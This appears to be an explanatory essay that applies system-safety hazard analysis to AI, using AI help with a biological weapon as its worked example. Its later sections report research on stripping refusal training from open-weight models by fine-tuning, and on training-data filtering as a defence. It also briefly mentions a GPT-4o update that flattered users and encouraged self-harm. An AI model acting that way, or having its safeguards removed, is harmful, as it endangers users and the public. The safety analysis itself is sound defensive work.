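# How AI hazard lists change across model, product and sociotechnical boundaries

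## What a hazard is and why it depends on the system boundary

Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in systems such as aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Its central term, *hazard*, roughly means a dangerous state of the system that someone could find and remove before anybody is harmed. What counts as a hazard depends on where the system boundary lies. If the system is an aircraft, flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, but the mountain itself is not, because no aircraft designer can move it.

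Developers, standards bodies and governments now also draw up hazard lists for artificial intelligence (AI), but they set the system boundary in different places. Some lists cover a trained model on its own, some a finished product, and some a whole society in which people use AI. The same harm can therefore be worded differently on each list, or be missing from one of them. The worked example from here on is an AI system helping an unauthorised person who is trying to make and use a biological weapon (the *prohibited project*). That harm looks different depending on whether the system under analysis is the model's learned parameters, the model with its safeguards, the application that people log in to, or the wider society of users, suppliers, defenders and governments. The vocabulary for distinguishing these four systems is older than today's AI and is easier to explain with a chemical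 plant.

### Loss, hazard and environment

A hazard analysis begins with losses. *How to Do a Basic STPA Analysis*, Thomas's chapter in the handbook for the System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method, defines a loss as any outcome that is unacceptable to the system's stakeholders. Losses include deaths and injuries, but also pollution, a failed mission, leaked information or a ruined reputation. To list them, analysts ask who the stakeholders are and what each one values, then turn each value into a loss. For example, if a stakeholder values a steady supply of electricity, the corresponding loss is "loss of power generation". A loss may depend on things that the designers do not control. It should not name a cause such as human error, because analysts look for causes later.

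A hazard sits one step before the loss. It is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss once the worst conditions outside the system are added. In short:

hazard + environmental conditions → loss

The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects whether the hazard becomes a loss. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it over empty land, nobody dies, and engineers call the event an incident rather than an accident. The release is still a hazard because the definition concerns the worst environment, so it stays on the list even if the wind blows away from the town nine days in ten. Engineers use that frequency to estimate how likely a loss is.

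An analyst can define a hazard as either an event (the release of chemicals) or a condition (chemicals in the air), as long as they keep to one of them.

Thomas defines a *system* as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. Most systems belong to larger ones, as an aircraft belongs to an air transport network. The *system boundary* separates the system from its environment. The analyst decides what is inside the boundary, because no physical object fixes it.

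### The chemical plant

Suppose the loss is the death or injury of people who live around a chemical plant. Whether residents die depends on how much gas escapes, which way the wind blows, how many people live nearby and how quickly they can leave. The plant's designers control only the first of these, so they could do little with a hazard defined as death or injury. It is more useful for them to draw the system boundary at the plant fence and define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Thomas treats a nuclear power station in the same way. Its engineers cannot control the wind and may have no influence over where the nearest city stands, but they can control the release of radioactive material.

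The hazard list grows when the boundary is widened to include local government, because conditions that were part of the environment become states that somebody inside the system can change. A council can refuse permission for any development that would put houses and a plant next to each other. It can also plan evacuation routes and make sure that hospitals are able to treat the injured.

| Condition that contributes to the loss | Who can change it | Boundary at the plant fence | Boundary that includes local government |
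|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals escape from the plant | Plant designers and operators | Hazard | Hazard |
| Homes stand within reach of a release | Local government, through zoning | Environment | Hazard |
| Residents cannot leave or get treatment in time | Local government and emergency services | Environment | Hazard |
| The wind blows towards the homes | Nobody | Environment | Environment |

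The environment also changes over time. A company may build its plant far from any town, and people may then move closer because they work there or because land near a smelly plant is cheap. The plant and the hazard on its list stay the same, but the loss the hazard can lead to has grown from a few workers to a neighbourhood.

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), the explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 people. An apartment building stood 450 feet from the plant, a 145-bed nursing home 500 feet away and a school 552 feet away. The explosion happened at 7:51 in the evening. If it had happened in the middle of a school day,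 the hazard would have been the same but the environment would have been much worse.

According to the investigators, those distances arose because the city "came to" the plant over the years and had no zoning rules to keep the two apart. Once people lived near the plant, their presence made such rules harder to introduce.

The disaster had causes both inside and outside the plant's fence. Investigators concluded that the building materials, including the construction of the storage bins, and the lack of automatic sprinklers plausibly contributed to the detonation. Outside the fence, the volunteer fire department had not planned or trained for a fire at the plant and probably did not know that the fertilizer could detonate. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016), a news release from the day of the vote, the chairperson attributed the severity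 to a combination of weak oversight, poor awareness of the hazard, inadequate emergency planning and the nearness of homes. A hazard list with its boundary at the fence would have covered the bins and the sprinklers but not the nursing home.

European law widened its system boundary after industrial disasters. When the European Union (1996) revised its rules on dangerous industrial sites, it pointed to the accidents at Bhopal and Mexico City and described the closeness of such sites to homes as itself a source of hazard. In 1989, European ministers had already asked for controls on land-use planning. The successor law, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), has separate articles on the operator's obligations, emergency plans and land-use planning.

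### Control as the guide to the boundary

An analyst could draw the plant's boundary at a single valve, at the fence or at the county line, and no fact about the pipework would prove any of these choices wrong. Thomas recommends including the parts of the system over which its designers have some control, because the purpose of the analysis is to eliminate hazards or limit their effects, and nobody can do that to something they can't control. Everything on the resulting list is within somebody's power to change, so it also serves as a list of duties.

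Aircraft collisions show how control over a problem can be divided among several parties. The designer of an onboard collision-avoidance system has some control over how far apart two aircraft fly, so for that designer the hazard is a violation of the minimum separation. Whether two aircraft that come too close then collide depends on visibility, weather and how alert the pilots are, which the designer cannot control. Other parties have some control over these conditions, since airlines choose and train the pilots and air traffic controllers can direct flights away from storms.

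A system boundary that follows one party's control can exclude better ways to deal with a hazard. For example, engineers might address a hazard in launching a spacecraft by changing the spacecraft, the launch pad or the launch procedure. If they look only at the spacecraft, they may accept painful compromises in its design when a different procedure would have handled the hazard easily. It therefore makes sense to analyse the larger system first and then divide the work among designers. But the larger system often has no single owner who could commission that analysis, as in West.

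A company can also abuse the choice of boundary by drawing it so that a danger falls outside and stays off the hazard list. The order of the work gives some protection. Stakeholders agree on the losses before anyone draws a boundary, and the analyst then writes beside each hazard the losses it can lead to. The deaths of residents therefore stay on the plant's list of losses however narrowly the company defines the plant. A reviewer who sees that the listed hazards explain only some of the ways those deaths could happen can ask who is responsible for the rest. This works only if there is such a reviewer and the company stated the losses honestly.

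### Three criteria for a hazard

Even with the boundary settled, it is easy to put the wrong things on the list. Thomas gives three criteria:

- A hazard is a state or condition of the system as a whole. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of a hazard, and a city downwind of the plant is part of the environment.
- A hazard will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It does not have to do so every time.
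- A hazard is a state to prevent. The system must never need to be in that state to do its job.

Thomas explains the last of these with "aircraft in flight". Flight should not count as a hazard, even though it seems to meet the definition. An aircraft in the air will crash in a bad enough environment, but aircraft must fly to be useful, so the only way to eliminate flight would be to stop building them. The analyst has to look for a narrower state that is closer to the loss and that flight doesn't require, such as "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" or the loss of the airframe's integrity. Designers can work to rule out both of these and still have a useful aircraft.

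Thomas turns hazards into requirements by reversing them, which also provides a simple way to check whether a hazard is stated correctly. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". Reversing "aircraft in flight" gives "aircraft must not fly", which shows that flight was wrongly listed as a hazard. A second requirement covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a plant releases toxic chemicals, somebody must detect the release and act on it. Neither requirement specifies a particular device, because doing so this early could rule out a better solution.

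It is not always clear whether a state is a hazard or a necessary part of normal operation. Acmena, a safety consultancy, gives the example of cleaning a kitchen. Washing a floor normally leaves it wet, so the hazard of the cleaning system is a wet floor that is open to the public. This agrees with Thomas. Acmena then narrows the boundary to the washing alone and calls the wet floor itself the hazard. Under Thomas's criteria, that holds only if the floor can be cleaned without leaving it wet, and Acmena does mention dry cleaning as a possibility. Whether a state is necessary can therefore depend on what alternatives the designer has. AI models raise the same difficulty, since doctors and students want a model that can explain how infections spread.

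### Other meanings of "hazard"

Much writing on AI uses the word differently. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", and every product contains some. An aircraft in flight is a hazard in this sense, and so is an intact tank full of poison. Designers should remove such hazards where they can, but the overall aim is to reduce risk to a tolerable level. The European Union's 2012 directive on industrial sites similarly defines a hazard as an "intrinsic property" of a dangerous substance or physical situation. ISO/IEC has a separate term, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply these terms to the most capable AI models and treat a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous event.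 Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), define an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of AI could plausibly lead to actual harm. They include near misses and also look for hazards in a system's design, training and operating context. They wrote the definition for incident reporting, where a broad definition is sensible.

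MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" more narrowly. Its AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories, one of which is "indiscriminate weapons". A response fails in that category if it enables, encourages or endorses the creation of such a weapon. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) state in *AILuminate* that the categories sort the content of responses and that the working group did not develop them to assess the risk of actual harm. MLCommons also restricts the test to one prompt and one response, which leaves out hazards that build up over repeated interactions. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can apply the benchmark to a bare model or to a system with guardrails. The list of hazards is the same for both, though the scores may differ.

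These meanings are all useful, but none of them ties a hazard to a party that can change it, and that tie makes a hazard list depend on the boundary. From here on, *hazard* has only its system-safety meaning: a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions outside it, will lead to a loss, and that the system never needs to be in to do its job. A category of forbidden content is not a hazard in this sense, but a dangerous capability may be, depending on where the boundary is drawn and what the system is for.

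### Safety cases

In many industries the hazard list feeds into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), covers safety only "for a given application in a given environment". Anyone writing a safety case must therefore first define the system and its environment, and the hazard list uses the same boundary between them. Conditions outside that boundary enter the case as assumptions. In the ministry's guidance on laying out such arguments, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the case for one system may depend on a neighbouring system being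 in a certain configuration.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs, whereas many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Such an update can make the application's safety case out of date even though the application's owner has changed nothing.

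## How a hazard is restated when the boundary moves

The deaths of residents stayed on the chemical plant's list of losses wherever the analyst drew the boundary, but the list of hazards changed. The same happens in any system, and an analyst can work out the change in five steps:

1. Fix the loss.
2. List the conditions on the path to that loss.
3. Mark the conditions that the responsible party can change or prevent. These are the *controlled states*.
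4. Write the hazard using only the controlled states.
5. Treat all the other conditions as environment and assume the worst about them.

To restate the hazard for a new boundary, the analyst keeps the loss and the list of conditions and repeats the last three steps. If the new boundary is wider, some conditions that were part of the environment become controlled states. The old hazard then becomes one cause of a new hazard, which also depends on those newly controlled states.

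Feakins and colleagues discuss AI systems whose developers specified the wrong goal. They ask whether this counts as a hazardous event only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage or a certain number of deaths, and who decides. In the procedure above, the amount of damage is part of how a loss is defined, so stakeholders settle it in the first step, before anybody looks for hazards.

For the fourth step, Thomas's template in the *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard by naming the system, the unsafe condition and the losses that can follow. The hazard itself should not contain the word "unsafe", because "Aircraft experiences an unsafe state" does not tell engineers what to prevent. "The model gives an unsafe answer" would be just as vague. Thomas also suggests grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because a longer list probably contains unnecessary detail.

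### Five levels of air traffic control

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, has a rule that "Hazards appear at the boundary of the system under assessment." The rule is in *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), the part of EUROCONTROL's *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006) on finding hazards, which Kosovo's civil aviation authority (CAAK) republished. CAAK's *TP 12 Guidance material for the application of SAM 1* (2016) lists the methodology as an acceptable way to comply with the requirements for changes to air navigation systems.

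EUROCONTROL illustrates the rule with reduced vertical separation, under which approved aircraft may fly closer together in height. Controllers need to know which aircraft have this approval. The example follows one kind of mistake through five levels:

| System under assessment | Hazard at its boundary |
|---|---|
| Sub-sub-system, such as pilot training | Flight-planning procedures are out of date |
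| Sub-system | The flight plan is wrong |
| System, such as flight data processing | Screens show the wrong approval status |
| Component of air traffic management, such as coordination between control centres | Centres exchange the wrong approval status |
| Air traffic management as a whole | Controllers apply the wrong minimum separation |

Each hazard can lead to the one below it in the table, and the last can lead to an accident. Someone changing the pilots' training treats out-of-date procedures as the hazard, while someone assessing air traffic management as a whole treats them as a distant cause of aircraft flying too close together.

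The loss remains the same at every level. EUROCONTROL asks people who assess a small part of the system to consider the effects on aircraft, even if the immediate effect is only more work for controllers.

Besides boundaries around equipment, EUROCONTROL mentions geographical boundaries, operational boundaries (such as one category of aircraft) and boundaries in time (such as one phase of a system's introduction). Boundaries in time matter for AI products too, since an analyst may look at a single exchange with a chatbot or at months of activity on one account.

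In the flight-planning example, one mistake leads to the next. Hazards of two subsystems can also combine. In Acmena's kitchen, the wet floor left by washing becomes a hazard of the whole cleaning system only if a second subsystem, finishing, fails to close off the area. The hazard of AI help with a prohibited project also arises from such a combination.

### Collision avoidance and automatic doors

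A wider boundary can also add hazards that have no counterpart on the narrower list. Two examples come from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Thomas uses her definition of a hazard, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to AI.

Leveson's first example is an onboard collision-avoidance device, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. Its designers considered the hazards of aircraft coming too close, the device contributing to a pilot flying into the ground or losing control, and the device interfering with air traffic control on the ground. The hazard list for air traffic control is larger and partly different. It also includes aircraft coming too close, but adds aircraft entering dangerous weather, flying into restricted airspace or entering a runway without clearance.

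If the system is only the device, the controllers are part of its environment, and interference between the two crosses the system boundary. If the system includes both, the interference happens inside it, and somebody there has to decide whether pilots should follow the device or the controllers. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the device and the ground controller gave pilots conflicting instructions. Leveson attributes the collision partly to the failure to resolve this conflict of responsibilities.

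Her second example is an automatic door. On its own, the door's hazard is closing on somebody. In a building, people must also be able to escape from a fire, so a sensible requirement is that the door opens on request. On a train, a door that met this requirement could open between stations at full speed. Train doors must stay closed while the train is moving and open only at a platform, but passengers must still be able to get out in an emergency between stations. The designers have to reconcile these requirements, which can conflict.

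Nobody could find all of these hazards by studying the door mechanism, because the mechanism is the same in both places.

Dobbe (2025) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that designers can build safety into whole AI systems but never into models alone. Dobbe's earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of software that predicts crime. To identify how such a system discriminates, its designer may need a boundary that includes the sources of its data and how police use its predictions.

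### The worked example as five conditions

In the worked example, the loss is *deaths from a biological agent released by someone who had AI help*. The analysis takes that person's intent to cause harm as given. Five further conditions lie on the path to the loss, and each has a yes-or-no answer:

- **c**: the capability to help is in the model's weights.
- **s**: a reply that helps gets past the safeguards.
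- **a**: nobody stops the account.
- **m**: the person obtains the materials.
- **d**: society's defences fail.

The loss needs all five. If L stands for the loss and ∧ means "and", then

L = c ∧ s ∧ a ∧ m ∧ d

A single "no" anywhere in the chain prevents the loss. For simplicity, the formula also assumes that five "yes" answers are enough to cause it. In practice, a model may help with only part of a project, and defences may save some people but not others. An analyst who wants more detail can replace the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, but the simple version is enough to show which side of a boundary each condition lies on.

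Some of these conditions can hold without any malfunction. A model that answers a difficult biology question correctly is doing what its developers trained it to do. EUROCONTROL's *Functional Hazard Assessment* warns about this kind of hazard, such as controllers relying too much on an alerting system because it works so well. EUROCONTROL therefore supplements its systematic search for failures with brainstorming sessions in which pilots and controllers suggest anything that might harm safety.

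### The hazard set

For any boundary B, the five conditions fall into two groups. Let x stand for the answers to the conditions inside the boundary, and e for the answers to those outside it. L(x, e) means that the two sets of answers together produce the loss. E(B) is the set of possible environments, and N(B) is the set of states that the system needs for its purpose. The hazard set is then

H(B) = {x : L(x, e) for some e in E(B)} − N(B)

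The hazard set contains every controlled state that leads to the loss in at least one possible environment, except the states the system needs for its purpose.

This notation restates Leveson's definition but is not her own. "For some e" expresses her worst-case environmental conditions, and subtracting N(B) expresses her rule that a hazard should exclude states the system must normally be in. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) already used separate symbols for the behaviour of a system, such as a commercial road vehicle, and the behaviour of its environment.

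At the weights boundary, the only controlled condition is c. If c is "yes", the loss occurs in an environment where s, a, m and d are also "yes", but if c is "no", no environment leads to the loss. The capability is therefore the hazard, unless the model's purpose requires it.

The safeguarded-model boundary includes both c (whether the model has the capability) and s (whether a reply gets past the safeguards), which gives four possible states. The loss can follow only from the state in which the model has the capability and a reply gets past the safeguards. If the model has the capability but the safeguards block every such reply, its state is hazardous at the weights boundary and safe at this one, although the model is the same.

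| Condition | Weights | Safeguarded model | Application | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: capability in the weights | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| s: reply gets past the safeguards | Environment | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| a: account stays active | Environment | Environment | Controlled | Controlled |
| m: person obtains materials | Environment | Environment | Environment | Controlled |
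| d: defences fail | Environment | Environment | Environment | Controlled |
| **Combination that can lead to the loss** | c | c and s | c, s and a | All five |

The societal boundary includes all five conditions, so the hazard is almost the same as the loss. A real analysis would still leave some things in the environment, such as weather and crowd movements.

### What happens to the old hazard

The table shows why a narrow hazard becomes one cause of a wider one. Suppose certain answers to c, s and a are dangerous at the application boundary, which means that some answers to m and d would complete the path to the loss. At the narrower safeguarded-model boundary, a joins m and d in the environment. The same answers still lead to the loss, so the answers to c and s must be dangerous at that boundary too. However, a dangerous combination of c and s does not always produce a hazard at the application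 boundary, because it does no harm if somebody stops the account.

This holds only while the loss and the list of conditions stay the same. The automatic door had a new hazard on the train because the building's list did not include "the train is moving".

Subtracting the necessary states can also remove a real danger from the hazard list. A model that teaches medical students how infections spread may need knowledge that would also help with a prohibited project. If its developers cannot separate the two, the capability belongs in N(B) and the hazard list at the weights boundary is empty. The danger returns to the list when the boundary widens to include the safeguards, because medical teaching may require a model that has the knowledge, but it does not require a reply that helps somebody make a weapon. Similarly, a train needs doors that open, but not while it is travelling at full speed.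 An empty hazard list at a narrow boundary can therefore mean either that the system is safe or that the danger is inseparable from its purpose.

The four boundaries fit inside one another only if one company trains the model, adds the safeguards and runs the application. An application owner that depends on another company's model may control *a* and perhaps some extra filters, while *c* lies in its environment. If it controls only *a*, its hazard is that an account working on a prohibited project stays active. The owner has to assume that the model has the capability and that the supplier's safeguards fail.

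Lee and colleagues note that capabilities can come from the software around a model, including its tools, as well as its training. An application might then give help that the model alone could not. The five-condition chain, which places the capability in the weights, leaves this out.

The system boundary can also be the edge of the developer's organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses this boundary to examine AI models that a developer uses internally, some of which may be able to change the company's own code and infrastructure.

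Sometimes nobody states the boundary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the language model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. In the biological example, that choice would decide whether s was a controlled state or an assumption about the environment. The reviewers recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system that the safety case covers.

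### What a narrow boundary must assume

An analyst who draws a narrow boundary has to assume the worst about everything outside it. At the weights boundary, the analyst can't count any protection from good safeguards, quick account bans, careful suppliers or a well-prepared health service. This can make a model look more dangerous than it is in its intended use.

But if the developer can remove the capability, the protection holds in every environment, even if somebody has stolen the weights and discarded the safeguards. This is a partial exception to Dobbe's claim that safety never lies in the model alone, because changing c to "no" would prevent this loss on its own. Dobbe's point still applies to the decision to remove the capability, since nobody can tell from the weights which doctors and students need it.

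EUROCONTROL is less strict than Leveson about how bad an environment the analyst should assume. In its assessment sessions, pilots, controllers and other specialists estimate how likely a hazard is to produce each of its effects, then use the estimates to identify the worst *credible* effect. In the notation above, this amounts to removing the least believable environments from E(B), so engineers don't have to design against coincidences that will probably never happen.

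That approach works better for wind than for a person who means harm, because a person can adapt to what the analyst has planned for. Someone who fails with one account can open another, or look for a weakness that the analyst considered too unlikely to matter. For the prohibited project, the stricter worst case is the safer starting point. An analyst who does rule out an environment should record the reason. EUROCONTROL asks assessors to justify and document their assumptions, and recommends that people who took no part in the assessment check them where possible.

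### Who designs the wider system

A wider boundary offers more places to intervene. Only one of the five conditions can be changed at the weights boundary, compared with two for the safeguarded model, three for the application and all five for society. Even if a capable model is already in circulation, suppliers can refuse to sell materials to people who should not have them, and health services can prepare for an outbreak. Some of these measures may also cost less, or do less damage to useful research, than removing knowledge from a model.

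As in West, however, the wider system has no single designer. This has caused trouble even in air traffic management, which has common rules and an international organisation to coordinate it. EUROCONTROL recommends that assessors look for hazards at the level of the whole air navigation system and then derive requirements for its parts, but *Functional Hazard Assessment* acknowledges that in practice they generally assessed one sub-system at a time.

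Leveson describes a similar problem with the safety of medicines. The controls on a social system often evolve without anyone designing them, and although each group does its best within its incentives, the results may be poor for society as a whole. In the worked example, the developer, the application's owner, the suppliers and the health authorities each control part of the chain. Because breaking the chain at any one point is enough to prevent the loss, each of them has a reason to leave the expensive work to somebody else.

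## The hazard at the boundary of the model weights

The developer who trains a model can break the chain earlier than anybody else, because training comes before there are any users, accounts or orders for laboratory materials. Training produces the *weights*, also called parameters, a large file of numbers that a computer needs to run the model. At the weights boundary this file is the whole system and everything around it is environment. The hazard is:

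*Weights held by an outside party can be brought, with effort below a stated budget, to give working help with the prohibited project.*

"The model knows biology" is shorter, but it fails Thomas's check. Reversing it gives "the model must not know biology", which nobody building a model for medical students or vaccine researchers could accept. The longer statement describes a narrower state that is closer to the loss, and each of its clauses affects what the developer has to do.

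### Who holds the weights

The five-condition chain described someone using a company's product, so the loss required a reply to get past the safeguards (s) and an account to stay active (a). A person with their own copy of the weights can run the model without any filters, and has no account for a company to close. If p stands for "an outside party holds a copy", the chain for that copy is shorter:

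L = p ∧ c ∧ m ∧ d

The developer can prevent the loss through p or c. The person's access to materials (m) and the failure of society's defences (d) are still part of the environment.

When medical teaching needs the dangerous knowledge, the capability alone can't be listed as a hazard, which leaves the list empty. Including possession in the hazard also helps with this problem, because such teaching rarely requires outsiders to hold the weights. Students can use a model that runs on the developer's servers. The combination of capability and outside possession can therefore be listed.

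Some purposes do require an outside copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, mentions organisations whose sensitive data must stay on their own premises and researchers who study how a model works internally. A developer who wants to serve them has to give up control of p and rely on c.

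### Effort and the stated budget

The words "can be brought" mean that a model's behaviour at release does not settle whether the hazard exists. An outside party can *fine-tune* the model, that is, train it further on material they choose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

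The hazard statement therefore needs a budget. Without one, every model would count as hazardous, since a rich enough organisation could train a dangerous model from scratch. Let R be the least effort that gets working help out of the weights and R₀ the stated budget. The condition c is "yes" when R < R₀, and the hazard is

p ∧ (R < R₀)

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to specify these before they test a model, just as medical researchers register their analysis plan before they see a trial's results. Otherwise a developer who gets a worrying result could decide that the imagined attacker was unrealistically skilled.

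For published weights, the budget should match what the best-equipped party who might share a modified model could spend. The budget of the person attempting the prohibited project is too low because, as Tse and colleagues point out, someone who has modified a model can pass it on, so many people may use one successful modification. The budget should also allow for the future, because copies of the weights will still exist when computing is cheaper and fine-tuning techniques are better.

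A test can show that R is below the budget but can't prove that R is above it, because even if testers spend the whole budget without getting working help, someone else may know a better way. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe.

"Working help" is the hardest clause to measure. It means help that somebody could act on, which excludes textbook facts and wrong answers. Testers mostly ask about harmless stand-ins, such as ordinary laboratory procedures, and infer from the answers how well the model could help with dangerous ones. Whether the help changes what a person achieves depends on that person and their surroundings, so testers can't determine it from the weights alone.

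### What the developer controls

Four controlled states follow from the hazard statement. The developer chooses the training data, can try to remove capabilities the model has learned, decides whether to release the weights, and protects them against theft. The first two affect R, and the other two affect p. A thief who obtains the weights can use them as freely as someone who downloaded them, so a developer who keeps a dangerous model on its own servers depends on the security of those servers for as long as the model is dangerous.

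Publication changes all four:

| Controlled state | Weights on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can change in a replacement model | Fixed for every existing copy |
| Capability removal | Developer can improve it and replace the model | Holders can keep the old version |
| Decision to release | Still open | Made, and irreversible |
| Security against theft | Needed | Irrelevant |

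Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single website, and no reliable method exists to stop them using or sharing their copies.

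The developer also can't watch for misuse or trace an incident to a user, and anyone who runs the weights can switch off filters that the developer supplied with them. Thomas sets two requirements, prevention and response. A developer that publishes its weights can meet only the prevention requirement, and only before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) should set stricter capability limits than developers who keep control.

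They also note that the largest models need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so only well-resourced groups of attackers can modify them directly. This raises R for the person who makes the modification, but it helps less if that person then runs the modified model for others.

### Refusals and the capability underneath

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, but the hazard at this boundary depends on how much effort it takes to undo, and the measured effort is small. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI retrained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, before the company released them. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Casper and colleagues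 count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. The version that Wallace and colleagues retrained scored above 20%, their rough estimate for human experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have recorded almost no capability. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases because their developers estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused.

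OpenAI's researchers also tried to make the model as capable in biology as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical knowledge and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. These resources are an explicit R₀, and the researchers applied them using OpenAI's own training tools. Some of the tests let the model search the web, so they measured slightly more than the weights alone.

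The threshold for concern was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help that allows them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this level. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

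According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. In the terms used here, the testers used R₀ and did not get working help for a novice, as far as their stand-in tests could measure. The researchers acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the testing method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

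Much of the evidence concerns a model that may have been too weak to be hazardous in the first place, so it gives little reason to think that safeguards inside the weights would keep a more capable model below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new methods.

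### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so one candidate method is to remove dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The models had the same architecture and differed mainly in whether the researchers had filtered the training text.

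The filter began with a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the stricter version, the researchers removed the remaining 8.42%. In a milder version, they used a small language model to examine the flagged documents from the final stage of training and keep those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

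O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are harmless, but many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for picking at random. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which their models did not see the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

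They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models still resisted learning the filtered material after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a rival technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. This matters because many organisations fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident.

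The largest of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend at least a million dollars, about ten thousand times as much. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows a large improvement over earlier defences, but only against attacks that almost anybody could afford. The experiment doesn't show how R compares with a seven-figure R₀.

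The experiment differs from the hazard in two other ways. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a model needs to give working help. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on the public questions, so it may have been unable to give working help even without a filter.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking made this harder, and the two techniques worked better together, but no defence in the study withstood every combined attack. The researchers add that the model may contribute little in such cases, because a person who can find the right passage could often read it unaided.

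The same weakness could be useful to a developer who keeps control of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. A medical researcher could then use the knowledge without everyone else having access to it.

### Partial removal

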